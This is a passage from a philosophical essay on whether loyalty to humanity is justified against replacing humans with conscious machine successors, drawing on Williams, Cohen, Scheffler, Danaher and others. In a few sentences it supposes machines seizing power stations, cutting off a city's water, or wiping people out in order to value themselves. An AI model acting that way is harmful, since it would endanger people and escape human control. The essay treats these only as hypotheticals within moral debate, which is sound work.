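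Williams also objects that nobody has thought about what it would be like to be the observer. She would have to experience every burn, every bereavement and every animal being eaten alive as vividly as if it were happening to her. Even a few seconds of this would be "an unendurable nightmare". He says that if we had any adequate idea of this suffering and acted on what we felt, we would destroy the planet if we could, along with any other planet that contained as much suffering.

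Singer and Savulescu reply, in passages that Grau quotes, that this objection applies only to negative utilitarianism, the view that we should minimise suffering and need not promote happiness. Singer says he has never held that view. An observer who also counted happiness would want to end the world only if the suffering outweighed the happiness, and Singer thinks only an extreme pessimist would expect that.

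Grau answers that Williams must have known what Singer believed, and used the simplest version of the observer because he thought the objection applied to every version. An observer in that much torment would find little consolation in also feeling the world's pleasures. Grau compares her with Alyosha in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. His brother Ivan asks him whether he would torture one small child to death to create a world in which everyone was happy in the end. Alyosha says he wouldn't.

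Grau admits that refusing to create a world is different from destroying one, but this difference seriously weakens his comparison. Alyosha refuses to sacrifice a child for other people's happiness, whereas someone who destroyed the world would kill every child, happy or suffering. Torment also impairs judgment. A man with a terrible toothache might agree to almost anything that would stop it, but we don't conclude that he would be better off dead.

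A utilitarian could imagine an observer who stays calm, but Grau doubts that anyone who really took on so much suffering could stay sane, and asks why we should defer to a figure so unlike us. This criticism is fair, because if we trust the observer only once we have made her calm enough to give a sensible answer, we are relying on our own idea of what is sensible. But utilitarians don't need the observer to claim that equal suffering is equally bad, and Williams's nightmare doesn't refute that claim.

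Williams says that our inability to care equally is "a condition of our existence and our sanity". Savulescu also points out that Singer exists while trying to care about all suffering. Grau replies that Singer accepts a duty to care equally, which is very different from feeling every creature's pain as his own. Williams is surely right about our feelings, but we can be impartial without feeling equally for everyone. A hospital manager could not do her job if she wept for every patient, but she can still give out beds according to need.

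### Internal and external reasons

Savulescu and Williams also disagree about what it is to have a reason. Suppose a farmer keeps hens in small cages and their distress doesn't move him. Williams argues in *Internal and external reasons* that what a person has reason to do depends on the motivations he already has. On this view, the farmer has a reason to give the hens more room only if sound thinking could lead him from something he already cares about to the conclusion that he should. If he loves his dog, for example, and would see on reflection that a frightened hen is not so different, he has a reason even if he has never noticed it. But if nothing he cares about could lead him to that conclusion, he has no reason to change, although other people can still call him cruel and ban the cages.

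A reason that depends on a person's motivations in this way is an internal reason. An external reason would apply to the farmer whatever he cared about. Someone who believes in external reasons can say that the farmer has a reason to give the hens more room simply because they are suffering, and that he fails to see it. Williams thought that all reasons were internal. Wilson (2016), in *Internal Reasons and the Limits of Philosophy*, considers this claim the key to Williams's criticism of moral theory and defends it with some qualifications.

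Savulescu believes in external reasons, which don't depend on what people care about, and uses them to argue against the human prejudice. Williams thought that personism, too, rested only on what people care about. Savulescu replies that we have a reason to value the capacities of persons, and don't just happen to value them. Similarly, he thinks we have a reason to relieve someone's pain because pain is bad, not because we disapprove of it. He objects that if Williams were right, parents who didn't care about their children would have no reason to care about them, and "anything goes".

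Grau thinks this is unfair to Williams, who counts loyalties and emotional reactions as well as desires among a person's motivations, and allows that reflection can change them all. An indifferent father might come to care about his daughter if he thought about her properly, and in that case he already has a reason to care. More importantly, Grau argues that external reasons, if they exist, could equally support loyalty to humanity. Whatever shows that a father has a reason to care about his daughter, however he feels, might also show that human beings have a reason to care about humanity. Savulescu gives no specific argument that external reasons favour the capacities of persons.

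Savulescu's own example involves partiality, since a father has more reason to look after his daughter than the girl next door. Anyone who accepts an external reason of that kind can't object to loyalty to humanity merely because it is partial. They could still object, as McMahan does, that being fellow humans is nothing like being someone's father. But that disagreement is about which relationships matter, and it would remain even if everyone agreed that external reasons exist.

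### Pain, whoever has it

Pain is the best case for value that doesn't depend on our attitudes. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday, although he knows the agony will be as bad on Tuesday as on any other day. Parfit thought that what agony is like gives the man a reason to avoid it, whether or not he cares about it now.

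Thomas Nagel argued in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that the badness of pain doesn't depend on whose pain it is. Suppose a woman wakes up after a car crash in terrible pain, with no idea who she is. She can still tell that the pain is bad and that somebody should do something about it. The pain seems to be bad because of how it feels, and it would feel the same if it were happening to someone else.

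Williams could agree that pain is awful for whoever has it, but still ask how that gives a farmer who doesn't care about his hens a reason to spare them. He might be right about the farmer's reasons, but it doesn't follow that a hen's pain is bad only because the rest of us object to it. Animals were dying in agony for millions of years before there were humans to object, and we normally think their pain was bad even then.

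When Williams says that there is no point of view except ours, he means that nobody else is judging whether human activities are important. A hen isn't judging them either, but she has a point of view in a simpler sense, because there is something it is like for her to have a broken leg. Pain may matter only from some point of view, since somebody has to feel it, but that point of view doesn't have to be human.

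None of this determines whom we should put first. Nagel thought people have reasons that come from their own projects and relationships, as well as reasons to reduce pain in general.

### What cosmic importance could mean

Kahane (2013) argues in *Our Cosmic Insignificance* that Williams conflates two questions. The first is whether value depends on anybody's attitudes, and the second is how important something is compared with everything else in the universe. We can ask the second question wherever value comes from, just as philosophers who think mathematics is a human invention can still use it to calculate the age of the universe.

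Kahane also separates importance from value. A stain on your suit is a bad thing. If you witness a terrible accident on the way to work, the stain is no less bad, but it no longer deserves any attention. How important something is depends on what else there is to care about, so its cosmic importance is how much attention it deserves when we consider everything. Kahane calls this "a view of everywhere", and it doesn't require the cosmos itself to have a point of view.

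The size of the universe makes very little difference. Kahane points out that pain is just as bad in a giant as in a Lilliputian, and just as bad in an infinite universe as in a tiny one. The observable universe contains about 300 sextillion stars, but as far as anyone knows, nearly all of it contains nothing that could suffer or enjoy anything. If there is no life elsewhere, Earth may contain everything of value. Humanity as a whole would then be immensely important, although each of us would still be one among billions. If the universe is full of other civilisations, humanity matters much less. We don't know which is true, so Russell had no grounds for his gloom, and Williams was wrong to say the question makes no sense.

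Kahane gives a good reason to worry about human extinction, much the same as the one Musk gave when he told Page that human consciousness was a precious flicker of light. But humans have this kind of importance because they are conscious and intelligent, and such beings may be very rare. Kahane says it isn't especially important that those beings be human, although we would be very hard to replace now that we are here. If people built a large population of conscious machines, humanity would no longer be alone and, on his account, would become less important. That needn't trouble someone whose loyalty to humanity is direct, since she never valued humans for being rare.

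### Four consistent positions

The dispute about value and the dispute about loyalty are separate, so there are four ways to combine the answers:

| | Humans come first | A wider good comes first |
|---|---|---|
| **Some value does not depend on attitudes** | Our relationship to humanity gives us a reason to stand by it, even if we feel nothing for it. | Suffering is bad and happiness is good, whoever has them, and we have reason to care about all of it equally. |
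| **All value depends on attitudes** | Humans matter more to us, and there is nothing deeper to appeal to. | All conscious beings matter to us, and there is nothing deeper to appeal to. |

Williams thinks that humans come first and that their priority depends on human concerns. Savulescu disagrees with him on both points. But a person could agree with Williams that value depends on human concerns and still care most about sentience. Grau thinks Williams would have no real argument with such a person, and would only point out that her values have no firmer foundation than his.

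Someone who believes in external reasons could also put humans first. Pugh and colleagues quote the political philosopher G. A. Cohen, who thought that one reason to preserve human beings is "that they are us". This could be a fact about our relationship to humanity that gives a reason even to someone who has grown sick of people, just as a son can have a reason to visit his father in hospital when he doesn't want to go. This position is consistent, but it probably needs the most defence, because its defenders have to show that the relationship is worth something and not just that people care about it.

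If all value turned out to depend on attitudes, Savulescu would have to give up his external reasons, but he could still care about persons and not about species. If the opposite turned out to be true, Williams would have to admit that he had been wrong about reasons, but he could then look for an external reason to be loyal to humanity. Kahane mentions a bleaker possibility, which he takes from the philosopher J. L. Mackie. If "valuable" means valuable whatever anyone thinks, and nothing is valuable in that sense, then nothing is valuable, however much we care about it. That would help neither side, since humans, hens and machines would all lack value.

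### "They are valuable to us"

The two views of value affect what people can say to those who disagree. Someone who thinks that all value depends on attitudes might say that humans are valuable to us, and that this is reason enough to defend them. Critics reply that others can use the same defence. The AI researcher in New York who thought it would be fine if humans didn't survive could say that machines are valuable to him. Machines that cared about one another could justify taking over the power stations by saying that they were valuable to themselves.

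Williams comes close to accepting this when he quotes Max Stirner, a nineteenth-century egoist. Stirner said that a tiger who attacks him is in the right, and that he is also in the right when he strikes it down: "I defend against him not my right, but myself." Williams has in mind the visitors who propose to eat us. But a tiger can't listen to reasons, and most conflicts don't involve one side trying to eat the other. If this were the only defence of loyalty to humanity, the stronger side would win and would have done nothing wrong.

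The critics are partly mistaken, though. Even if our values come from us, we don't have to approve of everyone who acts on different ones. A woman who thinks morality is a human creation can still condemn a torturer who enjoys his work. Her view also doesn't license machines to cut off a city's water supply, because she can say that they would be doing wrong even if nothing they cared about gave them a reason to stop.

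The machines might not care what she thought of them, but they might not care about an external reason either. In *The Ethical Philosophy of Bernard Williams*, Thomas quotes Williams asking what use a professor's justification will be when people break down his door and take him away.

The researcher in New York is easier to argue with. He presumably has friends, and perhaps a sister whom he would not give up to make room for a better sort of being. If so, he already cares about something that could lead him, on reflection, to take other people's attachments seriously. On Williams's own account, that is enough to give him a reason not to treat their lives as expendable. This argument might fail with someone who cared about nobody, but very few people are like that.

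A defender of humanity can also appeal to the rights of the people whom successors would displace. A man may be right that a wood would be lovelier than his neighbour's house, but he can't evict her to plant one. People alive now likewise have a claim not to lose their homes, plans and children for the sake of someone else's idea of a better world. A woman may spend her own money on designing humanity's successors, but she has no right to decide on everyone's behalf that the successors should take over.

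People can defend these rights whichever view of value they hold. Someone who believes in external reasons can say that everybody, whatever they want, has a reason not to kill or drive out other persons. Someone who rejects external reasons can point out that nearly everyone wants to be safe, and so has a reason to support rules that protect others too. That second argument is weaker against a being so powerful that it has nothing to fear from breaking the rules. A person who rejects external reasons would still condemn such a being for wiping people out, but might have to admit that it had no reason to hold back.

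Rights protect people from being displaced, but not because they are human. If a community of harmless conscious machines had lived somewhere for a century, humans would have no right to destroy it merely because humans are valuable to us. Rights also wouldn't rule out replacing humanity with machines if everyone freely agreed to it, as Shiller proposes. Someone who still objected would have to say what would be lost and why the machines couldn't make up for it.

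## Whether a better successor would make up for the loss of humanity

If every human being died tomorrow, eight billion people would lose the rest of their lives, and the human species would end. Most of what people value, such as music, friendship and science, would probably end too, since nobody would remain to care about it. A nuclear war could cause all three losses together, so it is easy to treat them as one. But each can happen without the others:

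| Case | Do people die early? | Does the species end? | Does what humans value end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plague kills nine people in ten, and the survivors rebuild | Yes | No | No |
| People stop having children, and machines that love music and one another carry on | No | Yes | No |
| Humans survive but stop caring about beauty, truth or one another | No | No | Yes |
| People stop having children, and nobody comes after them | No | Yes | Yes |

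An article in Salon (2023) names three kinds of extinction. Terminal extinction happens when the species dies out permanently, and final extinction when it also leaves no successors. Normative extinction happens when it leaves successors that lack something they ought to have. People who think successors ought to be conscious would count replacement by unconscious machines as normative extinction, while people who think successors ought to be human would count replacement by any machines.

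Derek Parfit compared a nuclear war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone. At today's population, the second war would kill about 80 million more people, so it would be about one per cent worse if we counted only deaths. Parfit thought the difference was far greater, because only the second war would end humanity's future. This reason, like the utilitarian case for delaying AI, is much weaker if happy and conscious machines would take humanity's place.

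### Loyalty to the people now alive

Shiller wants humans to die out in comfort and leave better lives behind them. He therefore minds early deaths and the loss of what makes life good, but not the end of the species. Some people who want faster progress in AI mind the deaths most of all. They say they are much more loyal to the human beings now alive than to the species, if the species includes everyone who might ever descend from us. If they extended their loyalty to beings who don't exist yet, they say, they would have at least as much reason to include future AIs, which will probably be more powerful than future humans. (That sounds more like a reason for an alliance than for loyalty.)

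A species is not a person, and living people have claims of their own. If machines kill a woman, no successor, however happy, can compensate her, because she gets nothing in return.

But loyalty to living people supports the survival of the species more than it seems to. Most people want there to be human beings after them, and many hope for grandchildren. If I am loyal to someone, I have some reason to care about her hopes, including her hopes for what happens after her death. The living are also a changing group. A baby born tonight will join it, and so will a conscious machine that engineers finish tonight. Anyone who would be loyal to the baby but not to the machine must think that being human matters.

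### Keeping what already exists

G. A. Cohen thought we should often keep a valuable thing even when we could replace it with a better one. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), he calls this attitude conservative, though he was a socialist and wasn't defending a party. He distinguishes two ways of valuing something beyond the amount of value it has.

One way to value a thing is as the particular valuable thing it is. Pugh and colleagues imagine that someone could build a more beautiful Great Pyramid, but only by knocking down the old one and building on the same spot. On Cohen's view, we might have good reason to keep the one we have. The other way is to value a thing because of its relation to oneself. A family may keep a rickety dining table that a grandfather built, though nobody else would want it.

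Cohen sees two reasons to preserve humanity. Human beings have a certain kind of value, which gives anyone a reason to preserve them, and they are also us, which gives us a further reason. He wouldn't even want to remove all our bad traits, because he suspects that some of them, perhaps including envy, are part of what makes humans the particular creatures we cherish.

The pyramid can last for thousands of years, but everyone now alive will be dead in about 120 years whatever anyone does. So to use Cohen's argument against gradually replacing humanity, we have to treat humanity itself as the thing to keep. It isn't strange to value a group this way. A village choir founded in 1890 has no founding members left, but the villagers could still object if the council replaced it with a better one from the city.

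A good enough replacement can outweigh Cohen's bias. It may then be right to accept the exchange, but it is also fitting to mourn what has gone. So a successor could be worth having and still not fully make up for the loss of humanity, because there would be something to regret. But someone who changes a ten-pound note for a twenty has nothing to regret, and a utilitarian who exchanged humanity for more happiness would have nothing to regret either.

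Pugh and colleagues suspect that Cohen's conservatism may be just status quo bias, the tendency to prefer whatever we already have. If a thriving machine civilisation already existed and someone proposed replacing it with humans, Cohen's principle would favour the machines, so it is at least not a disguised preference for humans. But this also means that it protects humanity only as it would protect any established and valuable population. Only the additional reason for preserving humanity, that humans are us, is a form of loyalty to humanity.

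*Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) suggests that people who want to bring about the best results can explain many cases like Cohen's without his principle, by counting a thing's history as part of its value. A new pyramid, however beautiful, would then lack something that the old one has. Humanity has some 300,000 years of history, which no new machine could match, but machines that lasted long enough would have more history than we do. Someone who only added up historical value would eventually have to count that in the machines' favour. Cohen's principle avoids this problem because it protects what exists now, not whatever will one day have the longest past.

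In *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, Quigley (2024) offers a simpler explanation: people become attached to the things in their lives, and losing them hurts. This is surely part of the explanation in the dining table case. It is a weaker reason to preserve humanity, because the pain depends on someone being there to feel it. If each generation cared a little less about having human successors, the last one might die out without any pain, though on Cohen's view there would still be something to regret.

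### Why we care that people come after us

*On the survival of humanity* (Frick, 2020) compares two reasons for keeping humanity going. One is that we should increase the number of happy lives. The other, which Frick favors, is that humanity has final value and we should respond to that value by sustaining it. Someone who loves tigers wants there always to be tigers, but she needn't want as many as the planet can hold. Frick's reason differs from the one in Hong's calculation, which gives humanity a share of resources because it would be a worse-off group. Frick thinks we should want humanity to flourish and not just survive in grim conditions, and that our reason to preserve it would probably disappear or be outweighed if our descendants' lives were not worth living.

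Scheffler starts instead from how much we depend on the people who will come after us. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks you to suppose that you will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy all human life thirty days after your death. He expects that many of your projects would then seem pointless to you. A scientist may spend forty years on a cancer treatment she knows she won't live to see, but she would probably stop if nobody would ever use it.

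You might be upset only because your children and friends would die in the collision. So Scheffler adds a case in which nobody dies early, but everyone has become infertile. He thinks people would still despair, as they do in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*. If he is right, we care a good deal about strangers who don't exist yet, and not only for their sake, because we think of a human life as having a place in a chain of generations.

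Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard think we also owe something to the dead. Many people made great sacrifices for posterity, which would have been for nothing if there were no posterity. A successor might satisfy some of these people but not others. An astronomer who spent her life cataloguing stars might be content to have machines finish the work, but a man who died defending his village so that his grandchildren could live there would not be content with a successor.

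### Fanciullo's miserable worlds

Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues that we should not give humanity's existence any value beyond the welfare of future lives. He first compares two futures. In one, people stop having children and humanity goes extinct without anyone dying early. In the other, people keep being born forever but are all miserable, with no hope of improvement. Extinction is clearly better, and he expects defenders of humanity to agree. He thinks they would say the same if the future lives were only slightly worse than no life at all. But if all the lives were just barely worth living, nearly everyone would prefer humanity to continue.

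He then moves from the slightly bad future to the slightly good one by improving one life at a time. At some point, humanity's future must stop being worse than extinction. To illustrate the difficulty, suppose that there will be 1,000 future lives, each worth either +1 or −1, that humanity's survival is worth another 100 in itself, and that extinction is worth 0.

| Good lives | Bad lives | Total welfare | Total with humanity's survival |
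|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 600 | −200 | −100 |
| 460 | 540 | −80 | +20 |
| 500 | 500 | 0 | +100 |
| 501 | 499 | +2 | +102 |

On this view, it is better for humanity to continue with 460 good lives and 540 bad ones, although most people would be better off never having lived. It is hard to see how anyone could justify that to them. A defender might reply that humanity's survival has value only when total welfare is positive, but then a slight improvement in a single life makes the score jump from 0 to 102. Fanciullo thinks defenders can avoid the bad result only with arbitrary restrictions like this one.

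*Human extinction and conditional value* (2025) replies that the problem affects only views on which humanity's existence is valuable outright, and that many views on which its value depends on some condition avoid it. A family reunion, for example, can have value beyond the pleasure each guest gets from it, but not if everyone has a wretched time. The extra value also needn't appear all at once. Suppose humanity's survival adds 50% to whatever positive welfare there is. Then 500 good lives score 0 and 501 score 3, with no jump, and nobody has to endure a bad life for the sake of the species.

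If the only alternative is extinction, this version always gives the same answer as Fanciullo about whether humanity should continue. But it can give a different answer from counting welfare alone when the alternative is a successor. A human future with a welfare of 100 would score 150, which is higher than a machine future of 120 but lower than one of 200. Fanciullo's cases don't rule this out, because he defines extinction as a future without human beings or anyone relevantly close to them, and compares it only with a future that has them. His argument shows that humanity's survival can't justify misery, but it doesn't show that we should replace humanity with any successor that would be slightly happier.

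I chose a half for convenience, and nobody has shown what the figure should be. At a tenth, humanity would score lower than the machine future of 120. Whatever the figure, a happy enough successor would score higher than humanity, just as a good enough replacement can outweigh Cohen's bias.

### Change and replacement

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen’s Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, ask whether Cohen's principle counts against using technology to improve human beings. They think that the principle, like partiality for humanity, permits a great deal of enhancement, including longer lives. The benefits may outweigh the bias in favor of what already exists, and people who try to improve human nature are usually changing part of it rather than replacing it.

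But if the family goes on replacing parts, eventually nothing will be left of the table the grandfather built. Small changes to human beings could add up in the same way, so we need to know what makes a successor a descendant of humanity rather than a replacement.

One opponent of successionism takes up this question in an internet forum. She grants that it would be hard to show that only biological humans have value. She simply prefers her own kind, as people prefer their own families, and wouldn't let anyone sterilise her relatives to make room for cleverer and kinder strangers. But she can accept a surprising amount of change:

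- **Slow change.** Each generation has children slightly different from itself and approves of them, until our descendants differ from us as much as we do from our ape ancestors. She accepts this. She would not accept it if chimpanzees raised llamas for meat, and the llamas became wise and good, peacefully sterilised the chimpanzees and took over.
- **Editing.** A woman changes her own genes one by one until she is what her remote descendant would have been, and she thinks carefully before each step. The writer is unsure, but leans towards accepting this.
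- **A faithful simulation.** A computer runs her family and all their descendants forward at enormous speed, and the last generation comes out into the world. She thinks this might be fine if the simulation made no mistakes and everyone in it lived a full and equally real life. She values her children for themselves, not as a means to grandchildren.
- **An unrelated but better being.** She refuses, unless humanity is almost certain to die out anyway.

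She also thinks that in practice we should leave the first three to ordinary biology, because the risk of getting a faster version wrong is too great. But this risk doesn't explain why she rejects the unrelated being even if nothing goes wrong.

For her, everything depends on how the successor came to exist. Biology can't be the explanation, because she accepts simulated people. What the successor is like can't be the explanation either. If engineers happened to build a machine tomorrow that was exactly like the people who would have come out of the simulation, she would reject it as a replacement, even though she would welcome those people as her descendants.

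We care about the difference between gradual change and displacement in other cases too, even if it may look arbitrary. Latin turned into Italian because each generation spoke a little differently from its parents, and nobody had to give up their own language for somebody else's. Cornish died out because English displaced it. People stopped speaking the old language in both cases, but only Cornish speakers had a reason to resist. A person can likewise accept that humanity will turn into something else but object to humanity being pushed aside.

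The approval of each generation is a less reliable test. Suppose that every generation is slightly more callous than its parents and happy about it. After fifty generations, nobody minds torture, yet each generation has approved of the next step. We could require the first generation to approve of the last, but then our medieval ancestors could probably have vetoed us. The test also depends on whose approval counts. A majority might decide that it is cruel to have an unenhanced child, and parents who still wanted one would lose something they cared about through a change that nearly everyone endorsed.

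Adoption raises a further difficulty for her. A couple who adopt a baby don't think of the baby as a replacement for the child they might have had. If people brought up conscious machines alongside their other children, taught them to talk and fish, and came to love them, it would seem wrong to disown those machines or call them unrelated to us. I think her stopping point is principled if it depends on whether the newcomers grow out of human lives or push them aside, but then it doesn't exclude machines merely because they are machines.

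### Who "we" are

In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli asks who "we" are when people say that AI might kill us all, and whether an AI could be one of us.

He compares two theories of what a person is. According to animalism, each of us is a living human organism. According to the psychological approach, each of us is a mind, which an organism supports. Brain transplants seem to favour the second theory. If surgeons put your brain into another body, and the person who woke up had your memories and character, most people would say that you had a new body, not that somebody else had your brain.

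Many who worry about extinction would not object if humans gradually evolved into a new species. Sauchelli therefore considers widening "us" to include any biological organism with the right connection to *Homo sapiens*, which might involve the ability to understand and develop our culture. An animalist could accept this, but she would have to say that humanity had died out if people slowly replaced everything except their brains with artificial parts. Sauchelli suspects that few would agree. On some versions of the psychological approach, a machine with the right mental life could be one of us, so we would not be completely extinct if only such machines survived. Sauchelli doubts that current AI systems qualify, because he isn't convinced that digital systems can have our kind of consciousness.

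These theories explain what sort of thing a person is better than they explain who succeeds whom. My great-granddaughter won't be me on either theory, but she will be my descendant. If having a mind like ours were enough to be one of us, a visitor from another planet could be one of us on the day she landed, without any connection to human history. We might give her the same rights as anyone else, but it would be odd to say that humanity had survived because she had.

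In *‘Humanity’*, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns discusses what the word covers and notes that Frick leaves open what the survival of humanity consists in. According to Sauchelli, she defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, partly because it may matter to us that the bodies are human. Sauchelli replies that we need a good reason why that kinship should matter. Cohen's second way of valuing may provide one, since the family's reason for keeping the table is that it is theirs. But this reason applies only to people who value human bodies in that way, and some people would gladly exchange theirs for one less prone to pain.

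### Artificial children

Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, thinks that a machine could be enough like us to take a place in the chain of generations. By offspring he doesn't mean that anyone has to bring the machines up. They would perceive the world much as we do and care about similar things, but would be harder to kill. He builds on Scheffler:

1. Much of the meaning of our lives depends on a "collective afterlife", the continued existence of beings like us after we die.
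2. We have reason to pursue projects that make what gives our lives meaning more secure.
3. So we have reason to make a collective afterlife more likely.
4. Artificial offspring are more likely than biological ones to provide a collective afterlife of the right kind.
5. So we have reason to create artificial offspring.

In support of the fourth step, Danaher says that machines would not need oxygen or water and could survive journeys between stars. They might be better at science and less prone to weakness of will. No woman would have to bear them, and they might avoid danger through a painless internal warning system. But he says they mustn't be drastically cleverer than we are, or they might lose interest in our projects. So he wants a successor that is better than us only within limits, whereas Shiller's argument favours the happiest beings we can make.

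Danaher tests his view by changing the asteroid case. In his version, the next generation will consist entirely of artificial beings with hopes like ours, and a disaster will wipe them out thirty days after your death. He thinks you would be as distressed as in the original case, which suggests that you can be just as invested in their future.

You probably would be distressed, but you might also be distressed to learn that an asteroid was about to hit a planet full of friendly aliens. The infertility case is a better test. Suppose nobody can have children any more, but machines like Danaher's will carry on. The cancer researcher would still have nobody to cure, though the machines might find her methods interesting. A composer might be greatly comforted to know they would play her music. A couple who had longed for grandchildren would be comforted much less, even if the machines were delightful.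 The machines would make up for part of the loss, and how much would depend on what each person had hoped for.

He claims only that we have a reason to create artificial offspring, and other considerations might outweigh that reason. He doesn't ask us to stop having children, and people could do both at once. On those terms, his proposal is compatible with a good deal of loyalty to humanity.

### A successor as a last resort

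If humanity is going to die out anyway, there is no longer a choice between humans and machines. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, imagine that an incurable virus or a ruined climate is slowly killing everyone. They believe humanity has great value and we should try to preserve it, but that if we can't, we should create successors that will save at least part of that value.

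Lavazza and Vilaça take their model from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother fears her sick daughter Josie will die. She plans to have Klara, an intelligent robot, study the girl so closely that it can take her place. Humanoid robots might likewise learn the memories, habits and tastes of particular people. Since there wouldn't be enough robots for everyone, somebody would have to decide whom to copy and whether to leave out our worst traits. Lavazza and Vilaça would prefer to give that decision to an algorithm. But the algorithm would need a standard for choosing between people, and the dying would have as much reason to dispute the standard as the choice.

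They would make the copies even if the copies felt nothing. Such machines could still behave well to one another and keep human knowledge, and might one day restart life from chemicals if it had died out. Someone who thinks that only conscious beings matter would see value only in the chance of restarting life, because that life might become conscious.

In the novel, Josie recovers, and Klara comes to think that she could never have replaced her. Klara could have learned everything about Josie, but what made Josie special was in the people who loved her. The same might be true of a copy of humanity. If every child died and a perfect robot took each one's place, the parents would still grieve, and the robots' good qualities would not show that the parents were wrong to do so.

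In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander considers which successors we might accept without such an emergency. He would want them to be conscious, to be distinct individuals rather than a single hive mind, and to have something like art, science, philosophy and curiosity. Any machine with a goal will probably study physics, because physics is useful, but he doubts that music would survive in a machine built ruthlessly for some other purpose. He doesn't expect us to solve the problem by merging with AI. People have never merged with their swords or cars, and although teams of humans and computers once beat computers alone at chess, a human partner now adds nothing.

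Alexander thinks that if our successors lacked consciousness, the loss might be total. Danaher agrees that consciousness probably matters, but he would judge machines by their behaviour, as we judge one another. That comparison is weaker than he suggests, because other people have brains like mine and nobody built them to imitate me, whereas engineers may build artificial offspring to behave as if they felt things.

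Alexander is uneasy even about a successor with everything on the list. He imagines an advanced alien fleet coming to kill all humans and take the Earth. The aliens may be conscious and full of hopes, but he expects that even Larry Page would want humans to defeat them. He concludes that rights to life, liberty and property matter here, and that he would be most willing to accept machines that didn't want to replace humans by force.

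As with Williams's visitors, a case in which the newcomers wrong nobody is a better test of loyalty to humanity. Suppose that humanity is dying out through infertility and has to choose who will inherit the Earth. It could welcome kind aliens who want to settle here, or have engineers build machines that would be happier than the aliens. Or the last human generation could bring up machines of its own, which would be a little less happy but would know our songs and remember us. A utilitarian would choose the happiest machines, other things being equal. Someone loyal to humanity would probably choose the ones we had brought up, and she could be glad to leave them the Earth while still wishing that there had been human grandchildren.

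## Whether the origins of these attachments discredit them

Suppose the last human generation decides to leave the Earth to machines it raised rather than to the kind aliens. A psychologist might explain that humans evolved in small groups, where those who stood by their own side left more descendants. People would then prefer the familiar machines whether or not the machines had the better claim. This explanation begins a debunking argument, which tries to show that a belief is unjustified because what produced it doesn't track the truth. Philosophers have aimed such arguments at loyalty to humanity, but concern for all conscious beings and the wish for a successor also have origins that could be questioned in this way.

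### A kangaroo at the kitchen table

In *Speciesism and Tribalism*, Jaquet imagines that Pam comes home from a night out and sees a kangaroo sitting at her kitchen table. Then she remembers eating mushrooms that make people hallucinate marsupials. There might still be a kangaroo in the house, but seeing one is no longer a reason to think so. If a perfectly reliable burglar alarm had also stayed silent all night, she would have a reason to think there was no kangaroo.

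Jaquet thinks the belief that humans matter more than other animals is in the same position as Pam's belief about the kangaroo:

1. The main evidence that humans matter more is that it seems obvious to most people.
2. It seems obvious largely because of tribalism, an evolved tendency to favour members of one's own group.
3. Tribalism doesn't track moral truth.
4. So the fact that it seems obvious is little or no evidence that humans matter more.
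5. Other intuitions suggest that species doesn't matter, so we should provisionally conclude that it is wrong to favour humans.

If we accept Jaquet's first four steps, we lose a reason to think that humans matter more, but he needs the fifth to argue that they don't. For that step, he relies on the intuitions that we shouldn't treat peaceful, intelligent aliens as we treat animals and that merely biological features are morally irrelevant. But a person can be horrified by the idea of farming aliens and still think that a pig's pain counts for less than a human's. Grau would also deny that being human, in the everyday sense, is merely biological.

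The argument most threatens the position of people who favour humans on intuition alone. Jaquet quotes the American judge Richard Posner, who said the intuition was "deeper than any reason that could be given for it". If Posner can't trust it, he has no other support for his view. The argument is less of a threat to someone who favours humans because she is sure that people with severe cognitive disabilities are everyone's equals, though Jaquet could try to debunk that conviction too.

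### Whether the preference is tribal

Jaquet uses "tribe" for any group that people identify with, including the fans of a rock band. In his account, people notice a division between groups, use signs such as clothing or accent to tell who is on which side, and then favour their own. The division needn't mean anything. In a 1973 experiment, the psychologists Michael Billig and Henri Tajfel divided people into two groups openly at random and asked them to share out money. Jaquet reports that the participants would rather give less to their own group than let the other group have more.

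People's treatment of animals fits this pattern. People easily tell humans from animals, treat animals far worse, and feel more for animals that resemble humans. But they might feel more for a chimpanzee than for an alligator because they can read a chimpanzee's face and are surer that it suffers. Jaquet also cites an experiment in which British participants matched words such as "pet" and "wild" with French names more often than with English ones. This suggests that people associate foreigners with animals, perhaps because calling someone an animal is a common insult, but it is weaker evidence that they see animals as a foreign tribe.

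If the same psychology produces racism and the preference for humans, people who score high on one should tend to score high on the other. Caviola, Everett and Faber tested this in *The Moral Standing of Animals* (2018) by giving online questionnaires to 242 American adults. Six questions measured speciesism, for example by asking whether animals always count for less than humans morally. Others measured prejudice, empathy and social dominance orientation, which is roughly how far a person approves of some groups ranking above others. A correlation of 0 means two scores have no linear relationship, and 1 means they rise together perfectly.

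| Attitude | Correlation with speciesism | After allowing for social dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Social dominance | 0.42 | – |
| Racism | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| Sexism | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Homophobia | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Empathic concern | −0.46 | −0.31 |

Racism and speciesism are modestly correlated, sharing about a tenth of their variation. The correlation almost disappears among people who are equally fond of hierarchy, so Caviola and colleagues suggest that a liking for hierarchy drives both attitudes. That is plausible, but they measured all the attitudes at the same time, so their data can't show what causes what.

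The questions also limit what the study can show about loyalty. They include whether humans may use animals however they want and whether circuses may keep them for entertainment. Someone who would save a child before a dog but objects to circuses keeping animals would answer no to both. The study may therefore be better evidence about people who like to dominate animals than about people who put humans first.

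It is also hard to explain something that nearly all people share by pointing to differences between them. Anxious people may eat more than calm people, but it doesn't follow that people eat because they are anxious. Likewise, people who like hierarchy may favour humans more strongly than others do, but that doesn't explain why people who dislike hierarchy favour humans at all.

In *The Psychology of Speciesism*, a blog post about the study, Caviola calls the research "purely descriptive" and says that what to make of it is a separate, moral question. He thinks the link between speciesism and racism might lead people to ask whether speciesism is wrong too. That seems a fair use of the finding, as long as they answer the question on other grounds.

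### What children would do

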